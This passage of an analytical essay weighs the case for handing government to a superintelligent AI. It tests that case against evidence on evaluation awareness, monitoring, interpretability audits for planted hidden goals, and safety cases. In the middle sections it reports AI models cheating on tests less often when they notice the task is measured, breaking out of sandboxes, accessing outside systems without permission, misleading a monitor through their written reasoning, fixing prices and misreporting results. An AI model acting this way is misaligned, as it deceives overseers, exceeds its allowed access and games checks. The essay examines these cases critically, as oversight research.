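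On virtue, Adelstein argues that evolution shaped people without regard to morality, whereas developers build AIs with moral aims in mind, so he sees no comparable limit on how compassionate or honourable an AI could become. He thinks AIs are already nicer and more reflective than people. He says Claude isn't coherent enough to be president, but if it were, he would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. On competence, he expects a world with superintelligence to face problems too hard for people, such as threats from small groups with enormous destructive power. New threats might also develop faster than any human could respond.

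He argues that humans left in charge would also make grave moral errors. Almost every past society practised some form of oppression that people now condemn, so the present one is unlikely to be the first to avoid serious mistakes. He gives the example of wild animals, which suffer in vast numbers while most people never think about whether that matters. He worries even more about digital minds, conscious beings that would exist as software. If they are possible, people could create so many that they would make up nearly everyone who ever lived. People have often neglected those who are different from them, and they could neglect digital minds on a much larger scale.

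Adelstein guesses that a future guided by a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of one guided by the correct view. He expects an unguided future if humans keep control, and guesses that it would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise, which is less than 1 per cent of what was possible. Much of the value at stake would belong to beings who don't exist yet, so someone who mainly wants a better life for people already alive has no reason to expect a hundredfold gain.

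### Being right and being obeyed

His evidence about virtue comes mostly from how models answer questions. A model that gives kind and thoughtful answers while people can retrain it might behave differently once they no longer can. The argument from design also implies a risk, because a company that could give an AI unlimited compassion could probably also give it unlimited loyalty to the company.

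A reader made a related objection in the comments published by Forethought, the research group that hosted the essay. The reader argued that whoever controlled an AI's mind could make it virtuous to encourage a handover, then seize control of every institution at once. Adelstein had replied that AIs controlled by corporations or states presumably wouldn't be virtuous. That reply addresses an AI controlled by bad actors from the start, but not a good AI that someone alters after the handover. In the essay, he suggests requiring several companies' AIs to agree before acting. This would make a takeover harder, though the same reader doubted that it would stop a conspiracy.

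Another reader doubted that an AI with no body and no risk of death could feel what is at stake in a moral decision. Adelstein answered that his claim is conditional, and that people should hand over power only if they have guarantees that the AI's moral reasoning is good.

Competence gives people a reason to listen to an AI, but Adelstein's argument also requires competence to be a reason to obey it. He compares a human veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, which would only make Carlsen play worse. The analogy is persuasive because both players want to win and the rules define winning. When a government chooses between funding hip operations for the old and nurseries for the young, people disagree about which result is better. An AI could predict the results of each choice better than any minister, but that wouldn't settle the disagreement. The beginner's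 veto would also be worth keeping if Carlsen might be trying to lose because he had bet on his opponent.

The argument from speed supports giving an AI authority over particular emergencies. Automatic switches already follow rules that engineers wrote beforehand to cut power to a damaged line before an engineer could notice the fault. An AI could defend a hospital's computers just as quickly, also under rules written beforehand, and explain its actions afterwards. If decisions about taxation or war had to be made in milliseconds, that would be a reason to slow the process down rather than give an AI authority over it.

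Adelstein's main objection to keeping AI as an adviser is that people would ignore its advice. Many people conclude that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give most of their money to charity, but rarely change what they do. He adds that people accept the corrections they mind least, so the errors that remain are the ones they most want to keep, and the AI's most radical advice would be the least welcome.

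The history of smoking shows that unwelcome advice can work. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. Most British men smoked at the time, and roughly one British adult in ten does now. Doctors kept advising people to quit, and elected governments added taxes and bans. The decline took more than seventy years, though, and millions of people died of smoking in the meantime. An AI with the power to ban cigarettes in 1950 could have saved many of them, but it could also have used that power to ban something harmless by mistake.

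A superintelligence should also be far better at persuasion than two epidemiologists. Adelstein's argument therefore applies only if the AI has excellent reasons but still can't convince people. That could happen if it refused to manipulate people and they didn't care about the victims. Otherwise, the public would probably come to follow good advice from an AI with an excellent record, and the AI would have little need for authority. The remaining danger would be that people followed it too readily, as the oversight committee in *AI 2027* did.

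The case for authority is strongest when the victims have no say. A man who refuses surgery mainly harms himself, but people who mistreated digital minds would harm others. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent soldiers to Little Rock, Arkansas, so that nine black students could attend a school that local officials had tried to keep white. More advice to the governor would not have got them into the school. But Eisenhower was enforcing a court ruling and answered to Congress and to voters nationwide, so the episode supports overruling a local majority more than it supports giving a ruler unchecked power.

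Most of the benefits that clearly need an AI to overrule the public would thus go to someone else, such as animals or digital minds. That fits awkwardly with an offer to improve everyone's welfare, unless "everyone" includes them. It also raises a problem for the idea of alignment. One reader asked what an AI aligned with human values would do if it discovered that those values were wrong. Keeping to them would continue the errors that Adelstein wants it to correct, but people might reasonably call it misaligned if it abandoned them. According to Forethought's summary of a later interview, Adelstein leans towards asking AIs to do what is objectively good rather than what humans would want on reflection, though he expects the two to converge.

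Even someone who shares that aim would have trouble recognising success. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog concedes that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable. If there is no objective moral truth, he would have AIs find a compromise among human values. One reader replied that the data needed for this doesn't exist. He voted for Brexit, and he says people keep telling him why and are always wrong. Another reader suggested a census of everyone's values, which would help if people knew what they valued and were willing to say so.

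### Who would lose their vote

One objection to a handover is that it would take decisions away from most of humanity. Adelstein replies that the value of voting probably lies in the decisions it produces. He adds that people already let representatives decide most things, that they don't let children vote, and that nobody thinks choosing a cancer treatment requires polling people who know nothing about cancer. But voters can dismiss a representative, and children can vote once they grow up. The cancer example works because patients share a goal with the doctor, and they can still refuse the treatment.

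He also thinks that if ruling people were wrong, a wise AI would notice and leave them alone, and he suggests a deal in which humans keep control of the resources near Earth. But even if the AI would restore people's freedom whenever they ought to have it, they would have it only because the AI agreed with them.

His most original reply is that human rule could disenfranchise far more beings than AI rule would. He cites an estimate by Bostrom that digital minds could outnumber humans by a quadrillion to one, but warns against taking the figure literally. If digital minds deserved political rights, equal votes would let them decide nearly everything, and humans could keep control only by excluding almost everyone. He estimates that at least billions of minds might benefit for every human who lost a say.

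A reader doubted that there would be so many digital minds, because people might build a few very large ones instead of many small ones. Adelstein answered that most minds would still end up digital if there were even a low chance of a few people making them in bulk. His argument also assumes that the AIs in charge would treat other digital minds better than humans would. He thinks this is likely, but the fact that the AIs are also digital doesn't guarantee it, since human rulers have often mistreated other humans.

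Even if all of this is right, it supports giving votes to digital minds rather than giving one AI the final say. If a superintelligence ruled alone, a quadrillion digital citizens would be as powerless as the human ones. Giving digital minds votes would also be risky, because software is easy to copy. The reader who worried about captured AIs predicted that the powerful would create digital minds in bulk to vote for their interests. A government that wanted to give digital minds the vote fairly would first have to decide who could create a voter, and whether a thousand identical copies should have a thousand votes or one.

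## Testing whether the promise of benevolence is true

Adelstein's case for a handover applies only to an AI that people have good reason to think is aligned. The public would need the same kind of reason before accepting the offer, and a promise of benevolence isn't one, because an AI that meant harm would promise the same thing.

The promise could fail in three ways: the AI could be lying, it could be sincere but mistaken about what welfare is, or it could be sincere now but want something else later. Each failure needs its own evidence, since a method that detects lying won't reveal an honest AI's mistakes about welfare.

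### Three honest rulers and one house

Suppose a town is short of family houses while many widowed people live alone in large ones. One of them, Margaret, is 84 and lonely but wants to stay in the house where she raised her children. An AI that equates welfare with happiness finds that people like her are more cheerful a year after moving to a sheltered flat, so it moves her. An AI that equates welfare with satisfied wishes weighs her wish to stay against the wishes of a family of five who want the house. It lets her stay only if her wish is stronger, however miserable she is there. An AI that puts rights first lets her stay because the house is hers, even if the family spends three more winters in a damp flat.

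All three AIs could honestly promise to improve welfare, so all three would pass a perfect lie detector test. People could learn which standard an AI uses by asking it about cases like Margaret's. But the standards lead to the same answer in most ordinary cases, so an AI could give reassuring answers to thousands of questions and still do something appalling in a situation nobody had thought to ask about.

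Adelstein's essay in Bentham's Bulldog gives an example with higher stakes. Totalism, a theory of population ethics, ranks worlds by their total welfare. Critical-level theories count an extra happy life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10, and compare a world of 10 million people with a welfare of 50 each to a world of 50 billion people with a welfare of 1 each. For a totalist, the first world is worth 500 million and the second 50 billion, so the first has 1 per cent of the second's value. A critical-level theorist subtracts 10 from each person's welfare before adding, which makes the first world worth 400 million and the second minus 450 billion. A sincere AI with the wrong theory could therefore lose nearly all the value it could have created, or create a world with negative value, and philosophers disagree about which theory is wrong.

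An AI's values could also change after people accept the offer. Someone might retrain it, it might design a successor that doesn't fully share its aims, or it might think harder about ethics and change its mind. A test can only measure the values the AI has when it is tested. If an AI ruled well for ten years and then turned cruel, people might never learn whether its values had changed or it had been hiding them from the start.

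### Behaviour in tests

The usual way to check an AI's intentions is to put it in an invented situation where it could misbehave and watch what it does. If it misbehaves, developers learn what they need to build safeguards against. In simulations, for example, Anthropic has caught models altering records, hiding a change to a program and mislabelling a transcript. Good behaviour in a test is reassuring only if the AI would have done the same in a real situation.

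*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The models judged 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. A score of 0.89 means that, given one random record of each kind, the model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 89 per cent of the time. The newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

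The researchers asked the models directly, so they treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would detect unprompted. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly, because a model could have hidden this ability by deliberately giving wrong answers.

Evaluators have already had to discard results because models' responses indicated that they were being tested. Anthropic didn't report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from a set of extreme scenarios, including an attempted murder, because the model's responses often mentioned being in a test. The programmer Simon Willison quotes this from the model's October 2025 system card, a safety report published with the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because its responses included such remarks too often.

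Recognising a test matters most if it changes what the model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt models into cheating. The model took the forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task measured behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57 and 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, so peralice calls the result tentative. On other tasks the model seemed almost unbelievably honest until peralice found that it had misreported the numbers in its own code.

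Good test results are harder to interpret when a model may know it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic gave models tasks that mostly required breaking out of a restricted environment. Mythos 5 used material from outside the environment in 39 per cent of them, and Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, did so in 3.1 per cent. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes its real behaviour harder to predict. The lower rate might reflect better behaviour or a better ability to spot tests.

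Some of the improvement is probably real, because Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well, at 3.3 per cent, and seems less influenced by thoughts that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's tools linked such thoughts to a specific choice in 36 per cent of audit transcripts for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much those thoughts changed behaviour, or in which direction.

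### When an AI explains its own conduct

People could also read the reasoning a model writes while it works, or ask it what it is doing. In July and September 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems without permission. The models were doing security exercises that should have had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 kept writing that everything it could reach was simulated. Anthropic at first concluded that Claude had made an honest mistake, but later said it shouldn't have relied on the model's word.

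Its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the history. The copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had clearly recognised the evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its steps. The researchers then restarted the model from just before it settled on its harmful plan and added stronger signs that the systems were real. The share of runs in which it wrote that they might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it overstepped its limits about as often as before. It mostly stopped when a message stated outright that it was dealing with the live internet.

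The model's behavior doesn't fit neatly into any of the three failures. Anthropic calls it "biased reasoning" and found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. Similarly, a man who has drunk three glasses of wine may decide that he is fine to drive, though he would take the keys from anyone else in his state. He is neither exactly lying nor simply misinformed. An AI ruler with the same habit could convince itself that each of its decisions served the public, and sincerely report that they did.

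A superintelligent AI might also talk its overseers into accepting dangerous actions. Anthropic has a monitoring system in which a second model reads transcripts afterwards and flags dangerous conduct. It would have flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, the figure rose to about 50 per cent. This suggests that the public should give less weight to a superintelligence's explanations than to its actions, though people may need the explanations to understand the actions.

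### Examination of the model's internals

Researchers can also study the calculations inside a model, which doesn't require its cooperation. In principle, this could expose a deceptive model even if it behaves perfectly. It can also make tests more realistic. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with recognising a test, and the models' behaviour on safety questions changed.

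In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well such methods find a hidden aim. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts.

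The most useful tool raised this to 58 per cent without examining the inside of the suspect model. It used a helper model to write many varied passages for the suspect model to continue. Tools that examined the inside did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on some of the easier models, but made almost no difference on models that had learned their behaviour from examples. One tool, which adjusted the model's internal activity to push it towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent.

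The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one would probably find more. But it had advantages that the public wouldn't have. It knew that each suspect was hiding something, and it got ten guesses. The suspects were also far less capable than a superintelligence.

Anthropic's researchers used similar tools on the July incidents and found only weak signs that Mythos 5's statements didn't match its internal state. One tool translates a model's internal activity into sentences, but those sentences are sometimes fabricated. The researchers still trust a model's written reasoning and answers to questions more than these readings, mainly because they have less experience interpreting the readings. For now, examining a model's internals can help people decide what to investigate, but it can't rule out a problem.

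### A record of good conduct

People could judge an AI by its record, as employers do when they trust a bookkeeper with the main account after years of honest work on the petty cash. A record on real tasks is less artificial than a test, and it can reveal incompetence and bad habits that nobody thought to test for.

Such a record is incomplete if nobody notices the misconduct. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* covers a report Anthropic published in October 2026. During tests and internal use, Claude models had submitted forms they shouldn't have, exploited basic software flaws and got around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effect. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*,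 Anthropic describes most of them as persistence, meaning Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

One model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. The police received the tip on 18 July, but Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, so for ten weeks anyone checking the model's record would have found nothing wrong. The incidents disclosed in July had a similar gap. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a case from January, which it found in August.

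Even a spotless record is limited evidence that an AI can be trusted to govern. If an AI makes 1,000 decisions without a serious error, a standard statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below about 3 in 1,000. An AI governing a country might make a million decisions a day, so that record would be compatible with almost 3,000 serious errors daily. The rule also applies only if later decisions resemble the earlier ones, and governing a country is very different from a narrow task such as handling parking appeals.

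An AI also has little to gain from misbehaving on small tasks. A bookkeeper planning a single theft large enough to retire on has good reason to handle the petty cash honestly until then. Likewise, an AI that wanted power for its own ends would do best to behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. People can't safely test what it would do then, because a realistic test would require giving it that power.

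### Written safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers prepare them for nuclear plants and railways. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote something similar for Anthropic's models, as practice for possible future obligations. They judged the risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with an internal review and a review by METR, an independent evaluator.

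Because the document lays out the whole argument, outsiders can challenge its weakest step. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the argument about sabotage draws on experience with earlier models, the behaviour that training rewards, and the results of pre-release tests. A critic who thinks the model recognised that it was being tested can challenge the conclusion drawn from those results. Li and colleagues want developers to report how easily a model could recognise each test, so that readers can take this into account when judging the results.

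A safety case inherits the weaknesses of the tests and records it cites. In June 2026, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be about as well aligned as Opus 4.8 (*System Card*, 2026). It later said that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment as severe as it found in the incidents. By September it was rating the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". Anthropic deserves credit for changing a published judgment. But the evidence that led to the change came from accidents on real systems, and a public that had accepted the offer might not be able to act on such evidence.

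### What ten passed tests are worth

Some arithmetic shows how slowly passed tests should build trust. Suppose someone starts out 50 per cent confident that the AI is benevolent and thinks that otherwise it is deceptive. A benevolent AI passes a certain test 99 per cent of the time, and a deceptive one passes 90 per cent of the time because it usually sees what the examiners want. After one pass, the probability that it is benevolent is

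(0.5 × 0.99) ÷ (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.524,

or about 52 per cent. Each pass multiplies the odds of benevolence by 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1. Ten independent passes multiply them by 1.1 to the power of ten, about 2.6, which takes belief to about 72 per cent. It would take 49 to reach 99 per cent. A single failure on the first test would cut belief from 50 to about 9 per cent.

A 90 per cent pass rate for a deceiver is plausible. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in about a third of runs, but behaved honestly in 93 per cent when the instructions mentioned measurement. The calculation also leaves out an AI that is sincere but mistaken about what welfare is. It would pass a test of honesty as often as a benevolent AI, so no number of passes could distinguish the two.

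The figure of 72 per cent holds only if the ten tests are independent, so that a deceptive AI that passed the first would be no more likely to pass the second. Tests of one system are rarely independent. From 2009 to 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them. A second laboratory using the same procedure would have got the same false result. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on the road.

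Ten tests of an AI may also share a feature that reveals they are tests, such as scenarios that are slightly too tidy because another AI wrote them. A model that notices this once can notice it every time. In the extreme case, where the model would either pass all ten or fail all ten, ten passes are no better evidence than one, and belief in its benevolence should stay at about 52 per cent. It is understandable that developers keep adjusting a model until it passes, but doing so makes the problem worse. The tests then help to shape the model, so its later passes are weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Different examiners would help if their methods differed, but two AI examiners that learned from similar text could miss the same things.

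When tests barely distinguish two AIs, people choose between them for other reasons. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra training in respecting limits. The version without it did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now thinks that leaving out the extra training was a mistake. The public would be even more tempted to choose the less cautious AI if it promised cures sooner.

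### Adelstein's six conditions

Adelstein wants AI to meet six conditions before people hand it most critical decisions, rather than asking them to rely on a promise. Some of these conditions are much easier than others for people to check when the AI is more capable than they are.

| Condition | What Adelstein looks for | What less capable people could check |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence of no hidden scheming, from consistently friendly behaviour when the AI could misbehave or from examining its internals | Failures, if they notice them. A patient deceiver could pass |
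| Philosophical aptitude | Real interest in moral truth, and better philosophy than the best humans produce | The quality of its arguments, but rarely whether its conclusions are true |
| No lock-in | Willingness to revise its values as evidence changes | Its present attitude, but not how it would respond in fifty years |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons | Whether its answers and actions agree, though a careful liar's would too |
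| Intelligence | Enough ability for each decision, and immense superiority before it takes most of them | A good deal, wherever an answer is easier to check than to find |
| Testing | Success at low-stakes work such as running a company, then a period of advising on high-stakes decisions | Results that they can measure, but not its conduct once nobody can remove it |

People can often recognise intelligence greater than their own. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it so that a computer can check each step. Checking the steps requires no mathematical talent. But nobody has an equivalent way to check a decision about Margaret's house, because people disagree about what would make the decision correct.

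Running a company would be a useful test of an AI's competence but a weak test of its character. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices, though it had earlier described the practice as unethical. Shareholders who looked only at the profits might have been pleased. They would have had to read the AI's correspondence with competitors to learn anything about its character.

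Adelstein suggests testing the AI's philosophical aptitude by surveying professional philosophers and designing benchmarks. Philosophers can spot a bad argument, so this would screen out a poor thinker, but it wouldn't show that a brilliant one had reached the truth. If people wondered whether the AI's conclusions were objectively right or merely appealed to the AI, Adelstein would have them ask it once they had some assurance of its aptitude, but they would then be trusting it on questions they couldn't check.

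A sensible person can be both coherent and open to new values, but it is hard to verify both at once. Suppose an AI announces that, after long reflection, it thinks people's wishes matter less than it used to believe. That could be moral progress, or it could be the third failure, a change of values that makes the original promise worthless. To tell which, people would have to judge whether the AI's reasons were good. Adelstein notes that current models seem more worried than most humans about locking in values, but his evidence is what the models say when asked.

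The condition on intelligence also makes the condition on alignment harder to verify. Adelstein wants AI to show immense superiority before it takes over most decisions, but the more it surpasses people, the less they can check its alignment. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* recommends handing over at a much lower level of ability. The AI safety group thinks people may have to let AIs manage the risks of more advanced AI, including by aligning their successors. It would have people defer only to AIs slightly above the minimum ability needed for that work, and only if those AIs aren't scheming and are sufficiently aligned. Such AIs would be much easier to examine than a superintelligence. But people would then rely on them to judge their successors, so a flaw that people missed in the first AIs could be passed on to later ones.

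Adelstein would give the AI power gradually, as people become more confident that it is benevolent. A gradual handover would expose incompetence, and probably many honest mistakes about welfare, while people could still correct them. It would be less effective against an AI that hid its intentions until the last step. Adelstein guesses that people will be able to verify alignment fairly soon after advanced AI arrives. If he is right, that is a reason to wait before handing over power.

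He also argues that within 500 years people will either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead, partly because a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, so if people are still alive under one, it must be aligned. But that evidence would come only after people had accepted the offer. Survival also wouldn't rule out the second failure, since an AI with the wrong idea of welfare might care for everyone's health very well and still move Margaret out of her house.

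## Whether good results would give it a right to rule

If people could somehow confirm that the AI was sincere, capable and right about welfare, they would know that it could rule well. That would not show that it had a right to rule, just as being able to open every door in a street does not give a locksmith the right to go in.

David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2007) divides the right to rule into two parts. Authority is the moral power to give people duties by issuing commands. Legitimacy, in his narrow sense, means that a ruler may issue and enforce its commands because of the process that produced them. Suppose the AI sends Margaret, the widow in the large house, a tax bill. If the AI lacks authority, its demand alone gives her no duty to pay, and if it lacks legitimacy, it does wrong by taking the money from her account.

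### The case for judging by results

Instrumentalism is the view that a government has a right to rule if it produces better results than any available alternative. It is most attractive when the gains are large. Nearly 5 million children a year die before they are five. If an AI government would halve that number and an elected one wouldn't, anyone who prefers the elected one owes an explanation to the parents of the children who would have lived. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), an online debate with Estlund, the economist Bryan Caplan said he found "because I know best" a much better claim to power than "because there are more of us".

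Estlund agrees that results matter. If fairness were the whole point of democracy, he argues, a country could replace its elections with coin flips, which would treat everyone equally because nobody could influence the outcome. Hardly anyone would accept this, so even people who value democracy for its fairness must also expect it to produce better decisions than coin flips would.

If good results were enough to give a right to rule, too many rulers would have one. Suppose Danish officials would run Britain's railways and hospitals better than British governments do. Few people would conclude that Denmark has a right to take over. An instrumentalist can reply that the British would resent it, and that resentment is a bad result. But then the takeover would become acceptable if the Danes drugged the water so that people stopped minding, and most people would think the drugging made the takeover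 worse.

### Mill on the good despot

John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), rejected the old saying that despotism would be the best government if the despot were good, calling it a "radical and most pernicious misconception". For the sake of argument he granted the despot good laws, fair courts and light taxes, but he pointed out that achieving these would require an all-seeing ruler. The ruler would need correct and detailed information about every district, and would have to supervise everything with only 24 hours in a day. No king could do that, but a superintelligence with access to every network, and as many copies of itself as it had chips, perhaps could.

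Mill objected that people with no say in public affairs would stop thinking about them, since few people think hard about a question if their conclusions can't affect anything. He expected their sympathies to shrink too, because people who can do nothing for their country stop caring about it.

This is still an argument about results. Mill thought the main element of good government was improving the people themselves, so a despot who got everything else right would still fail. The objection applies even if the AI is far wiser than any human, because the harm comes from people having nothing to decide. But this prediction could be wrong, because people might put the same energy into choirs, allotments and raising children. Mill's evidence was largely a contrast between ancient Greece and Rome and a supposedly stagnant East, which reflects Victorian prejudice more than history.

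Mill imagined a despot who held back and allowed a free press, elected councils and local self-government. He argued that a majority would eventually oppose this despot on something. The despot could then give way and become a constitutional king, crush the opposition, or face a conflict he would eventually lose. A superintelligence might avoid this choice by changing the majority's mind before the conflict began. Mill came close to describing this when he wrote that under a good despotism people's minds are "formed by, and consenting to, this abdication".

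Mill allowed two exceptions. Free nations could appoint a temporary dictator in an extreme emergency, provided that he used all his power to remove obstacles to freedom. That might justify giving an AI power briefly during a pandemic, but not indefinitely. The second exception is more awkward, because Mill had in mind only countries "at all advanced in civilisation". He worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and in *On Liberty* he defended despotism over "barbarians" if the aim was to improve them. A superintelligence might see everyone alive today as Mill saw Indians. Anyone who thinks this reasoning was wrong when applied to the British Empire needs an objection that would still apply if the ruler really did know better.

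### Why knowing best is not enough

The political scientist Robert Dahl used "guardianship" to mean rule by a specially qualified elite. His guardians would need to know what is good for the public, know how to achieve it, and have the virtue to pursue it. Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, attributes to Dahl three arguments against guardianship: ordinary people are as competent to judge moral truth as any elite, an elite that did know the truth wouldn't act on it unless the people controlled it, and only the people can say who belongs to the elite.

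If an AI were truly wiser and truly benevolent, the arguments about competence and motives would fail. The argument about selection would still hold, because someone would have to identify the best candidate, and several rival AIs might claim to be it. Shaveko rejects all three arguments because governing takes virtues and skills that some people have more of than others. That is surely true, but as Mill wrote in a line that Estlund quotes, "the difficulty is in ascertaining which of the two it is," and the more capable people would still have to be identified.

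Estlund thinks even real expertise doesn't by itself give someone the right to rule. He calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Doctors are allowed to operate mainly because their patients consent, and medical knowledge alone wouldn't give them that right. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he considers adding the premise that whoever actually knows best may make and enforce the law. This would make the inference valid, but if Catholicism were true, it would also let Catholics impose it on people who had thought about it honestly and disagreed.

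He proposes instead that a claim to rule must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, including mistaken ones. An objection based on the belief that one's own race should rule others doesn't count, but an honest doubt does, even if it is misplaced. For example, someone could reasonably object to giving graduates more votes. Even after researchers correct for known differences such as race and class, graduates might share a bias that nobody has thought to look for. It would be just as reasonable to worry that an AI had picked up such a bias from its training.

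A less accurate ruler can therefore have a better claim than a more accurate one. Estlund accepts this and compares democracy to a jury trial. If a jury acquits a man whose neighbour knows he is guilty, the neighbour still may not imprison him. The verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because trials are fairly good at finding the truth and are acceptable to people with very different views. Estlund thinks democratic laws bind people for the same reasons.

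Caplan replied that this seems close to a circular defence of democracy. The philosopher Jason Brennan, whose answer appears in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, argues that ignorant and irrational people shouldn't hold power over others. He avoids claiming that experts deserve power. His argument might justify taking away some people's votes, but it doesn't show who should have the power instead. If an AI set the standard of competence, perhaps no human would meet it.

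Estlund's own theory may offer a better argument for the AI's right to rule. He thinks refusing consent sometimes has no moral effect. Suppose a man's neighbour has helped him for years and now needs help clearing a garage. It would be wrong of the man to refuse to work under the neighbour's direction, so Estlund thinks he has a duty to follow the neighbour's instructions whether he agrees or not. Estlund calls this normative consent and uses it to explain why people who never agreed to democracy should still obey its laws. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* objects that, if the idea works at all, it binds people to whichever procedure best solves the moral problem, and that might not be democracy. If the AI would save millions of children, perhaps the public would be wrong to refuse its rule, and the refusal wouldn't count.

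Estlund could answer that reasonable people would still doubt the AI. He also says that the duty to help in the garage doesn't entitle the neighbour to use force, as a government must. But that doubt may not last. No sensible person now doubts that computers play better chess than humans, and after decades of excellent advice people might stop doubting an AI's economic forecasts too. They would probably still disagree about its idea of welfare.

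### Reasons that are hidden and reasons nobody could follow

The philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and that rulers must be able to justify using that power with reasons all citizens can understand (summarised in Rost, 2026, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*). By this standard, a ruling AI would have to give citizens reasons they could understand, not just assure them that it had worked out the right answer.

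Rost distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that people can't understand. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely offenders are to commit another crime, as long as they were warned about its limits and it didn't determine the sentence. COMPAS was a simple statistical model, but its developer kept the workings secret. People could have followed its reasoning if the developer had published it, and better tools for examining AI systems might reveal other hidden reasoning. Neither publication nor better tools would help with reasoning that human minds can't follow, just as a vet can't make a dog understand an injection by explaining it.

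Rost expects a superintelligence to reason in ways people can't follow, because it would lose its advantage if it were limited to reasoning they could. If so, a wiser AI would be harder to justify in Rawls's terms. But reasons are often much harder to find than to follow. Scientists took decades to establish how badly leaded petrol harmed children, yet a voter can grasp the case for banning it in a minute. A decision to close a thousand schools, however, might rest on a forecast with millions of interacting causes, which the AI could honestly summarise only by saying that closing them turns out better. It could offer a simpler explanation, but that might not be the real reason. People could forbid the AI to act on reasons they couldn't check, but they would then lose any benefits that depended on those reasons.

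*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) suggests substitutes for explanation when nobody can explain every decision. The system's operators could publish stable principles, send plain-language letters about serious decisions, and let people challenge those decisions before an impartial reviewer. Central banks work a little like this. Few citizens could follow a bank's forecasting model, but many understand why it has an inflation target and can see whether it meets the target. An AI with full power to rule, though, could overrule any reviewer.

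Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that showing a decision was correct can't establish that the right body made it by the right procedure. Even if the AI proved that moving Margaret was best for everyone, she could still ask why it was the AI's decision to make.

### Whether people could judge its record

The AI has a stronger case for a right to rule under Joseph Raz's theory of authority, because the theory doesn't require people to understand the AI's reasoning. Under his service conception, an authority is legitimate if people do better at acting on the reasons they already have by following it than by using their own judgment. For example, walkers caught in fog on a mountain already have a reason to get down alive. If they are more likely to do so by obeying their guide than by reading the map themselves, the guide has authority over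 their route.

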